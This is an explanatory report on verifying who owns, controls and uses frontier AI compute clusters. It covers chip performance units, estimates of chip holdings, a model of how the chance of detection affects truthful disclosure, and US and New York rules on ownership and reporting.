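# Verifying who controls frontier AI compute, and how the chance of detection affects disclosure

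## AI compute, and the reports made about it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done with it. Companies need very large amounts of it to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments and auditors increasingly want to know who controls the machines that supply it, how big those machines are and what runs on them. Much of what they can learn comes from the companies' own statements, and verification means checking those statements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, defines verification in general terms as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Whether a company tells the truth depends partly on how likely a lie is to be detected, so the subject has an economic side as well as a technical one.

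### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that carries out the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly by doing very many multiplications and additions at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, and researchers adopted them for AI around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the term "AI chip" only for high-end chips meant for data centres, which excludes the processors in phones and games consoles.

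A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and supplies them with power and cooling. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. One data centre can hold several clusters for different customers, and one cluster can extend over several sites. Sastry and colleagues (2024) count any compute that works as a single system as one cluster, however far apart its parts are, but note that developers typically keep the parts together because communication over distance is inefficient. The largest clusters now outgrow a single data centre, according to Shilov's 2026 article for the hardware site Tom's Hardware, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. An inspector who counts the chips in one building may therefore count only part of a cluster.

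In a training run, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training takes more compute than any other step of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, sets the threshold for large-scale use at thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Running the model for users, called inference, also requires chips. Much of the same hardware can do both jobs, so an inventory of a cluster is not enough to determine what the cluster is used for.

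### The units

An amount of calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in operations per second, which chip makers write as FLOPS, and the capital S often causes confusion. One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second. A speed means little unless the length of the numbers is also given, because a chip handles 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, commonly twice as fast.

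Total processing performance (TPP) is a unit from US export controls that corrects for this. The office of the US Commerce Department that writes those controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because industry counts each such step as two operations, so that 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed on the datasheet. A chip reaches 4,800 TPP with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

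The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a benchmark for other chips, illustrates the conversion. Nvidia lists its 8-bit speed as 3,958 teraFLOPS. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and a footnote in the datasheet gives half the value without it. The official definition of TPP uses the value without sparsity, called the dense value. So the speed is 3,958 / 2 = 1,979 teraFLOPS, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The 16-bit figures give the same result. Someone who missed the footnote would report 31,664 TPP and accidentally double the reported size of the cluster.

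Under the US export regulations, in the copy kept by CustomsMobile, licence applicants must add up the TPP of the individual chips, so 10,000 H100s come to about 158 million TPP. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), one recent US rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, counted over a single data centre or several linked ones. That equals 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article on the same rule, gives a figure of roughly 760.

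Researchers mostly prefer the H100-equivalent to total processing performance (TPP). For its public dataset *AI Chip Owners*, the research organisation Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two units usually agree, but they can differ for chips that cannot work at 8 bits, for which Epoch AI substitutes the 16-bit speed. If it then divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, as its description suggests, a chip with 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits counts as 0.15 of an H100, while its TPP is 0.30 of the H100's. A report on a cluster of older chips should therefore state which unit it uses.

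Both units measure theoretical peak capacity. They leave out memory and networking, which also affect real performance, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) pairs a TPP limit with a limit on memory speed. They also don't measure how much calculation a cluster has done, which depends on its running time and the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. The table gives a worked example for a cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. It uses NVIDIA's maximum of 700 watts per chip and Epoch AI's estimate that a whole site draws roughly twice the power of its chips.

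| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (dense, 8-bit) | 100,000 × 1,979 teraFLOPS | 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Total processing performance | 100,000 × 15,832 | 1.58 billion TPP |
| Power of the chips | 100,000 × 700 W | 70 MW |
| Power of the site | about 2 × 70 MW | about 140 MW |
| Calculation in 90 days | 1.98 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

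A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the same amount of calculation at the same efficiency, but would need 900 days. A true statement of a cluster's size therefore gives only an upper limit on what its user could have trained in a given time.

### Why governments single out compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for an authority to govern, and they give four reasons. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold hardware because it is physical, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it with almost no effort. Compute comes in countable units. And a handful of firms dominate the main steps of chip production, from design to fabrication. The UN Scientific Advisory Board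 says that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Board adds a more basic reason, that frontier AI cannot do without compute. The amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold.

Sastry and colleagues write that computational power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This seems right for the rated capacity of chips in a known room, but it considerably overstates how easily the use of those chips can be verified, since a rack has the same TPP whether it is training a forbidden model or a permitted one.

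Sastry and colleagues also list several reasons to expect less of compute as a point of oversight. Better algorithms and chips let developers reach a given capability with less hardware. Some narrow models may be dangerous even though they need little compute. Controls give people a motive to evade them, and careless oversight could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power. The UN board adds that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, which defeats checks on where hardware is shipped or located. These objections count against relying on compute alone to govern AI, but they are weaker against the narrower idea that an authority should know about the largest clusters.

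### Two claims in one report

A report about a cluster usually contains two claims that need separate checks. One is about who controls the cluster, meaning who decides what it does and who may use it. The other is about how many chips the cluster has, where they are, and what they have computed.

Suppose a company reports that it runs 20,000 H100s in one building, that a research consortium rents them, and that the consortium trains weather models. An inspector could count the chips in the building but would need other evidence, such as company records, to identify the consortium's backers. Even if those records identified the backers conclusively, they might not show whether the chips were used for weather models. Determining who controls the chips is complicated because, as Epoch AI notes, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

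On the technical side, Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, verifiers have to establish that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they have to establish that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody keeps hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Identifying who controls a cluster is not among these goals. That is understandable in a scheme for agreements between states, where the signatories are already known. When the parties are companies, some of which are subsidiaries or tenants of others, someone first has to identify which company is in control.

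### True reports, false reports and silence

Suppose a rule requires companies to report the size, use and controlling party of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. A company with a cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents makes a true report if it states all three correctly. The report is false if any item is wrong, for example if the company gives the size as 12,000 or names a front company as the controlling party. A mistake such as the sparsity error also makes a report false, although a penalty may well depend on intent.

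A company with 30,000 H100-equivalents that fails to file a required report has an undeclared cluster. A company with 9,000 has no duty to file, and neither does a company with 30,000 in a country without the reporting rule, so neither does anything wrong by staying silent. Either may still publish a statement, which may be true or false.

From outside, an owner with nothing to report looks the same as one hiding a cluster, and often only the wording of the rule separates them. For example, an owner might have five linked sites with 8,000 H100-equivalents each. If the rule counts each site separately, every site falls below the threshold and the owner doesn't have to report. If the rule adds up linked sites, an owner who doesn't report is hiding a cluster of 40,000. As clusters spread over more sites, more cases will depend on whether the rule combines them.

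### Detection as a chain of four steps

In ordinary speech, to detect something is to find it. For a company that considers a lie, finding is only the beginning, because a false or missing report costs it nothing until an authority has taken four steps. The authority has to find the fact that contradicts the report or the silence, attribute it to a particular person or company, prove it to the standard that the law demands, and impose a sanction. The detection probability p is the chance that all four happen:

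p = P(found) × P(attributed, if found) × P(proven, if attributed) × P(sanctioned, if proven).

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability that applies only to the cases that passed the earlier steps. Since no factor can exceed 1, p can't be higher than the smallest factor.

With a chance of 0.9 at every step, p is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the authority still lets about a third of cases go. If the chance of proof falls to 0.1 and the others stay at 0.9, p drops to 0.073. Raising the chance of finding from 0.9 to 1, through perfect surveillance, would then lift p only to 0.081, while doubling the chance of proof to 0.2 would lift it to 0.146. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the four chances for AI clusters. A real estimate would also have to specify a period, since a cluster that goes unnoticed this year may be found next year.

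The conditional form matters because how a fact comes to light affects the later steps. If aerial images reveal half of all undeclared clusters, but the authority can name who controls them in only a fifth of those cases, it can name the controller of 10 per cent of all undeclared clusters. If sellers' records reveal only a fifth of the clusters, but the authority can name the controller in nine out of ten of those cases, the total is 18 per cent.

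The hardest step for the authority depends on the kind of report. A false report gives it a document to check and a signatory to hold accountable, so the difficulty is usually finding a contradiction or, if the lie is about how the compute is used, proving it. If the lie is about who controls the compute, the signatory may be a front, and the hardest step is identifying who actually controls it. An undeclared cluster has no report to check, so someone must find the cluster before the authority can act.

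Rules can reduce how much an authority has to prove. Baker and colleagues point out that a party under inspection might simply refuse to cooperate. An agreement could define refusal as a violation, and the other parties could presume that it conceals a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The authority then has to prove only the refusal. Where no duty exists, there is nothing to sanction, so the last factor is zero and p is zero, even if the authority knows a cluster's size, address and owner.

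## Ownership, control and use

Several parties usually have rights over the same chips, so identifying a cluster's owner often doesn't establish who decides what the cluster computes. An authority that wants to hold someone responsible has to know what each party can do.

### The parties and their powers

The legal owner is the company that holds title to the chips, often a special-purpose company that investors set up to hold one asset and the debts that paid for it. The beneficial owners are the people or entities that ultimately own or profit from that company, directly or through other companies. The operator runs the data centre or cloud service and can grant or cut off access. A tenant rents capacity, and a tenant that trains AI models on it is a tenant developer. The tenant's own customers send requests to its models or pay to have them adapted. Lenders and governments may have a veto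 without owning any chips, lenders through the loan contract and governments through, for example, an export licence.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, owns chips, operates them and develops models on some of them. In other cases, different parties hold the roles. Outside investors or the builder of a data centre may co-own compute that people associate with a single technology company. Epoch AI notes that this is the case for some of xAI's data centres and will be for Hyperion, a site Meta is building. A company may also own a cluster outright but have pledged it as collateral for debt.

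The table gives the usual distribution of powers, though a contract can change almost any entry.

| Party | Sell the chips | Reassign them to another user | Switch them off | Inspect their use | Choose the workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Yes, unless a lender or licence forbids it | When the lease ends | Usually through the operator | As far as the contract allows | Only if it is also the user |
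| Beneficial owner | Indirectly, with enough votes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Operator | Only if it is also the owner | Yes, for unrented capacity | Yes, at once | Power, traffic and accounts, seldom content | For unrented capacity |
| Tenant developer | No | Within its share, if it may sublet | Its own jobs | Its own jobs | Yes |
| Tenant's customer | No | No | No | Its own requests | Within what the tenant offers |
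| Lender | After a default | After a default | Rarely | Accounts and collateral | No |
| State | Can block a sale | Can forbid a user | By legal order | By legal power | Can forbid, seldom choose |

A tenant developer with a long contract has most of the power to decide who uses a cluster and for what, which is what control means here. The operator can cut the tenant off, but it can't make the tenant train a different model and may not know which model the tenant is training. An authority therefore needs to go to the tenant with questions about use, and to the operator in an emergency. A legal owner that only collects rent may be of little help in either case.

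Control of compute can also move without a sale. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis owned by SpaceX, the parent company of the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the site at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the rent at $1.25 billion a month, which also covers part of a second site, Colossus 2. The deal transferred the choice of workload from SpaceXAI to a competitor without moving the chips or changing their owner.

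### Estimating who owns the chips

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have bought, so researchers at Epoch AI estimate the numbers. They work out the total number of chips sold, mainly from vendors' revenue and average prices, and divide it among buyers. The division is easy for some chips: they assign Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

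Nvidia is harder, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and sells them to many customers, often through server manufacturers. It has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). It then compares the result with the companies' capital spending and corrects shares that look wrong. For example, analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending. That seemed wrong during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent.

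They also correct for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar buys them

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is about 1.03 to 1.06. For xAI the researchers use the capacity of its known data centres, and for CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, they use the chip counts and power figures that it publishes. To express the uncertainty, they run simulations that draw many values for each uncertain input, and report the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

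Epoch AI calculates from its dataset that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and those of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 per cent. This concentration is convenient for an authority because five companies could report on most of the known stock.

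The percentages rest on a loose definition of "held". Epoch AI says that it aims to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, and that it attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". It counts Colossus 2 as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. When a developer rents compute, Epoch AI counts the chips as the cloud company's. The result is closer to a list of operators than a list of legal owners, and it is least reliable as a measure of control where a tenant has a long lease.

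Epoch AI states several other limits of its estimates. They don't show which country the chips are in, and the Chinese figure leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent from clouds abroad. Vendors book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip can be counted as a cloud company's before the company receives it. Vendors' accounts also don't show whether a buyer passed chips on, as Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore, allegedly did. About a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips belongs to owners for which Epoch AI can't give separate figures.

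### Estimating who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI added a separate count of the compute that five large US developers use for research, training and inference. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025 and the main evidence behind each.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own statement of electrical power |
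| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An estimated share of Meta's chips, plus rentals |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres, plus rentals |

The accompanying documentation has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

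The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. It allows a 10 per cent chance that the figures include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the chips. As a check, it also made an estimate from rental prices and OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

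Anthropic has published no comparable figure. Epoch AI widened the interval because the estimate rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 suggests less capacity, since it was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. However, a single campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. A total above one million seems plausible, but an auditor would want stronger evidence than a competitor's memo.

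For Google DeepMind the researchers work downwards from the parent company:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents.
2. About 69 per cent of them were installed and running, or 3.42 million.
3. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models accounted for 35 per cent of the cloud half, mostly through business customers of the Gemini models, and that DeepMind had 57 per cent of the other half.
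4. DeepMind's share is then 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46, and 0.46 × 3.42 million is about 1.57 million. The published median from the full simulation is 1.58 million.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35 and 57 per cent figures are largely guesses. DeepMind's interval therefore extends from 1 million to 2.5 million, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

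"Use" here means access. A developer that rents 100,000 chips and leaves 20,000 idle still counts as using 100,000.

### Why the two counts differ

Renting explains most of the gap between ownership and use. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave own almost all of the 2.9 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI and Anthropic use between them. By contrast, much of the compute that Google and Meta own is not used by their own frontier labs. Some companies both rent chips out and rent them from others. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and in 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, starting in October. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Adding the chips Google owns to the chips Anthropic uses therefore counts some chips twice.

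The ownership count also includes chips that are still in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million, which is 31 per cent of the compute sold, 38 per cent of the compute running with a one-quarter delay, and about half with a two-quarter delay. A longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, however. The article's conclusion that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's compute still holds on the later figures, but by a smaller margin if installation is slow.

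A smaller difference comes from models that one company develops and another runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20 per cent of Microsoft's revenue from these sales and didn't pay for the compute, so Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise that total by up to 25 per cent, to almost 2.2 million. These accounting conventions don't show who controls the compute. A developer that can't move the chips from serving customers to training a new model doesn't fully control them, even if it pays for their use.

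### Three legal tests

Laws need firmer criteria than research datasets do, and lawmakers usually base them on shareholdings. For frontier developers, New York looks for anyone with a beneficial stake of at least 5 per cent. The US Affiliates Rule applies when restricted parties' combined stakes reach 50 per cent. A recent US rule on remote access to large clusters depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based.

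The thresholds differ partly because meeting them has different consequences. Being listed in a register is a fairly small burden on a shareholder, so a low threshold is tolerable. The 50 per cent test automatically extends a trade restriction to a company, and at 5 per cent it would restrict many companies in which a restricted party has no real influence.

### The Affiliates Rule

The US Entity List identifies foreign parties that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that fall under US export rules. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but it covered a legally distinct subsidiary only if the government listed that subsidiary too. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and buy through it until officials found the new company and published another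 rule to add it. The listed company could then set up another.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended export restrictions to any foreign entity in which one or more listed parties own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, individually or together. The bureau also applied this test to its list of military end users and to some parties under financial sanctions. It took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used the same test for sanctions, so that exporters could reuse checks they should already have been making. The bureau invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

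Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent reach the 50 per cent limit, in an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the restrictions extend to both, although the listed company's economic interest in B is only 25 per cent. If the listed company instead owns 49 per cent of A, and A owns all of B, neither falls under the rule, although the listed company's economic interest in B is 49 per cent. Where several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies even if it comes from the smallest shareholder, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains.

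The rule required exporters to determine who owned the other parties to a transaction and held them strictly liable, so an honest mistake was no defence. The government's screening list would no longer contain every restricted company. An exporter that knew of a listed shareholder but couldn't establish the size of the stake had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. A committee of government departments could exempt particular affiliates, and affiliates could request an exemption.

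The automatic restriction does not cover a company that a listed party controls but does not own. The National Law Review gives board seats and management rights as possible means of such control. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a red flag, which obliges the exporter to look more closely. The rule does not cover a US company, even one wholly owned by a listed party.

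The rule took effect immediately, on 29 September 2025, according to *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. At a summit in Busan on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China's suspension of export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule after six weeks, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and provided for its automatic return the next day. It also contained a rare estimate of the rule's practical effect, that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year.

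The automatic return didn't happen. The two governments extended their trade truce in September 2026, and on 9 November the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. The rule was therefore not in force in November 2026, although the bureau had neither withdrawn nor changed it. The National Law Review gives 10 January as the day the rule returns, while Dechert gives it as the last day of the suspension. This history matters for deterrence because a company deciding whether to arrange its shareholdings to avoid the rule has to guess whether the rule will be in force when its next chips arrive.

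### One cluster under the three tests

In a hypothetical cluster of 50,000 H100s, an Irish special-purpose company owns the chips. Its shareholders are a Canadian pension fund with 48 per cent, two companies on the Entity List with 30 and 18 per cent, and an American cloud firm with 4 per cent. A landlord houses the chips, and the cloud firm operates them. A developer in Singapore rents 80 per cent of the capacity, 40,000 chips, for six years. The developer's only shareholder is a Chinese company that appears on no US list. A bank financed the purchase and must approve any sale of the chips.

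The result of each test depends on which company an authority applies it to. For simplicity, the table assumes that the cloud firm has many small shareholders and that a parent is a company that owns more than half of the shares.

| Company under examination | 5 per cent stake | 50 per cent in aggregate | Seat of ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose company | Pension fund and both listed companies | Not covered, at 48 per cent | Ireland |
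| Cloud firm | Nobody | Not covered, as a US company | United States |
| Developer | Its Chinese parent | Not covered, as the parent is unlisted | China |

A 5 per cent test reveals two listed companies' stakes in the special-purpose company. The 50 per cent test leaves the company unrestricted, though a chip seller would have to treat the two stakes as a red flag. Under the parent test, it is an Irish company with no foreign parent. If one of the listed companies bought another 2 per cent from the pension fund, the next shipment of chips would need a licence under the Affiliates Rule, even though the same people would be running the same jobs in the same building. The parent test connects the developer with China, which may matter a great deal under a rule on remote access, but the Affiliates Rule doesn't cover the developer.

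An authority that starts with the chips' registered owner will not reach the developer by any of these tests, because the developer holds no shares in the special-purpose company. It will find a pension fund and two minority investors, none of which can start a training run. It will miss the cloud firm, which could disconnect every user within minutes but whose 4 per cent stake is too small to report. It will also miss the landlord, which could cut the power, and the bank, which could block a sale. To identify the developer, the authority needs the lease or the cloud firm's customer records.

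Finding the developer may still not be enough to establish who controls the chips. The developer might have promised a customer exclusive use of 30,000 of them and let the customer decide which models to train on them. That customer would then control 60 per cent of the cluster without owning a share in any company involved, and none of the three tests would identify it from any starting point in the table.

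A rule could require operators and tenants to name anyone who may choose the workload on, say, more than a tenth of a cluster for more than three months. In the example, the cloud firm would have to name the developer, and the developer its customer. This test would fit the meaning of control much better than a shareholding test does, but it would be harder to enforce, because the evidence is in private contracts and the parties could stay below the threshold by splitting one long lease into several short ones or spreading it over several front companies.

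## Duties to disclose, and the penalties for false or missing reports

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union put most duties on developers, who must report on their models, risks and incidents, and in New York, their shareholders. These laws do not require operators or tenants to name whoever may choose a cluster's workload. For less than fifteen months, the United States also required reporting of the clusters themselves.

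### The American duty to report clusters

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Developers of the most powerful models had to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights and share the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This second duty applied even to companies that owned or ran chips but didn't train models.

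The order set a provisional threshold, which the department could change. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networks of over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. That is about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, or about 101,000 at their 16-bit speed, which is half that. The order did not specify the number format, so a company with 70,000 H100s could have disagreed in good faith with the department about whether it had to report. The order also counted each data centre separately, so the capacity of linked sites was not combined.

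The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully withholds required information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that owns 50,000 H100s, but the prison term may matter to its managers. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and its definition of a cluster counted the chips' speed without sparsity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final.

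Later federal measures address other matters. A remote-access rule covers certain foreign customers of large clusters, and the Chip Security Act covers the location of exported chips. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Two days later, two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the federal government. An owner who does not disclose a cluster's size therefore generally breaks no federal AI rule. The states have done more to require reports.

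The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would keep their authority over models from deployment onwards. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) think states may still move faster than Congress.

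### Who must report in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The bill text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, count towards the total. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, and 10,000 would take about 146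 days.

The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for large developers at $100 million in compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Revenue is easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts, but a revenue test misses a company that has raised billions and sold nothing. Two New York legislators have proposed closing this gap with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

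All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

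None of these provisions requires a developer to state how many chips it used, where they were or how much compute the training took. The 10²⁶ threshold determines who is covered, but a developer works out for itself whether it has passed the threshold and doesn't have to submit the calculation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to ask for it.

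### Section 1428: the owners of the developer

The duty closest to the question of control is in section 1428. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) has the full text. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The statement goes to an office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and must give:

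- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, under rules that differ between private and listed companies;
- three contacts for inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of the developer, or did so in the preceding five years. Suppose a private developer files on 1 January 2027. Its founder owns 30 per cent, one fund owns 12 per cent and another owns 4 per cent. A third fund held 9 per cent until it sold its stake in 2023, and a fourth held 7 per cent until 2021. The developer must name the founder, the fund with 12 per cent and the fund that sold in 2023. The five-year rule makes it harder for an investor to stay off the list by selling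 shortly before the filing.

An investor might instead split a large stake into several small ones. The Act partly covers this, because it defines a person to include a group acting in concert. Five funds with 4 per cent each that follow one manager's instructions would probably count as one holder of 20 per cent. An authority would still have to find out that the funds act together, which the statement would not show.

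If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and the look-back does not apply. Most listed companies have no shareholder that large, so their lists will often be empty. This gap matters more for companies listed in countries with weaker disclosure rules. In the United States, federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5 per cent of a voting class of shares to identify themselves.

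The two thresholds can also conflict. A private developer with a listed parent meets the condition for the 5 per cent rule because it is private, and the condition for the 50 per cent rule because its parent is listed. The section doesn't specify which rule prevails. The Act also doesn't define beneficial ownership, so it is unclear how to treat a founder who has 12 per cent of the capital but most of the votes. The Act refers to control when it defines affiliates, but only to add up their revenue.

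A developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or the reported information changes materially. A change in the supply of compute does not by itself require early renewal. Under section 1428, a deal like Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 would not require a new statement from either company, because it changes neither their shareholders nor the ownership of a model.

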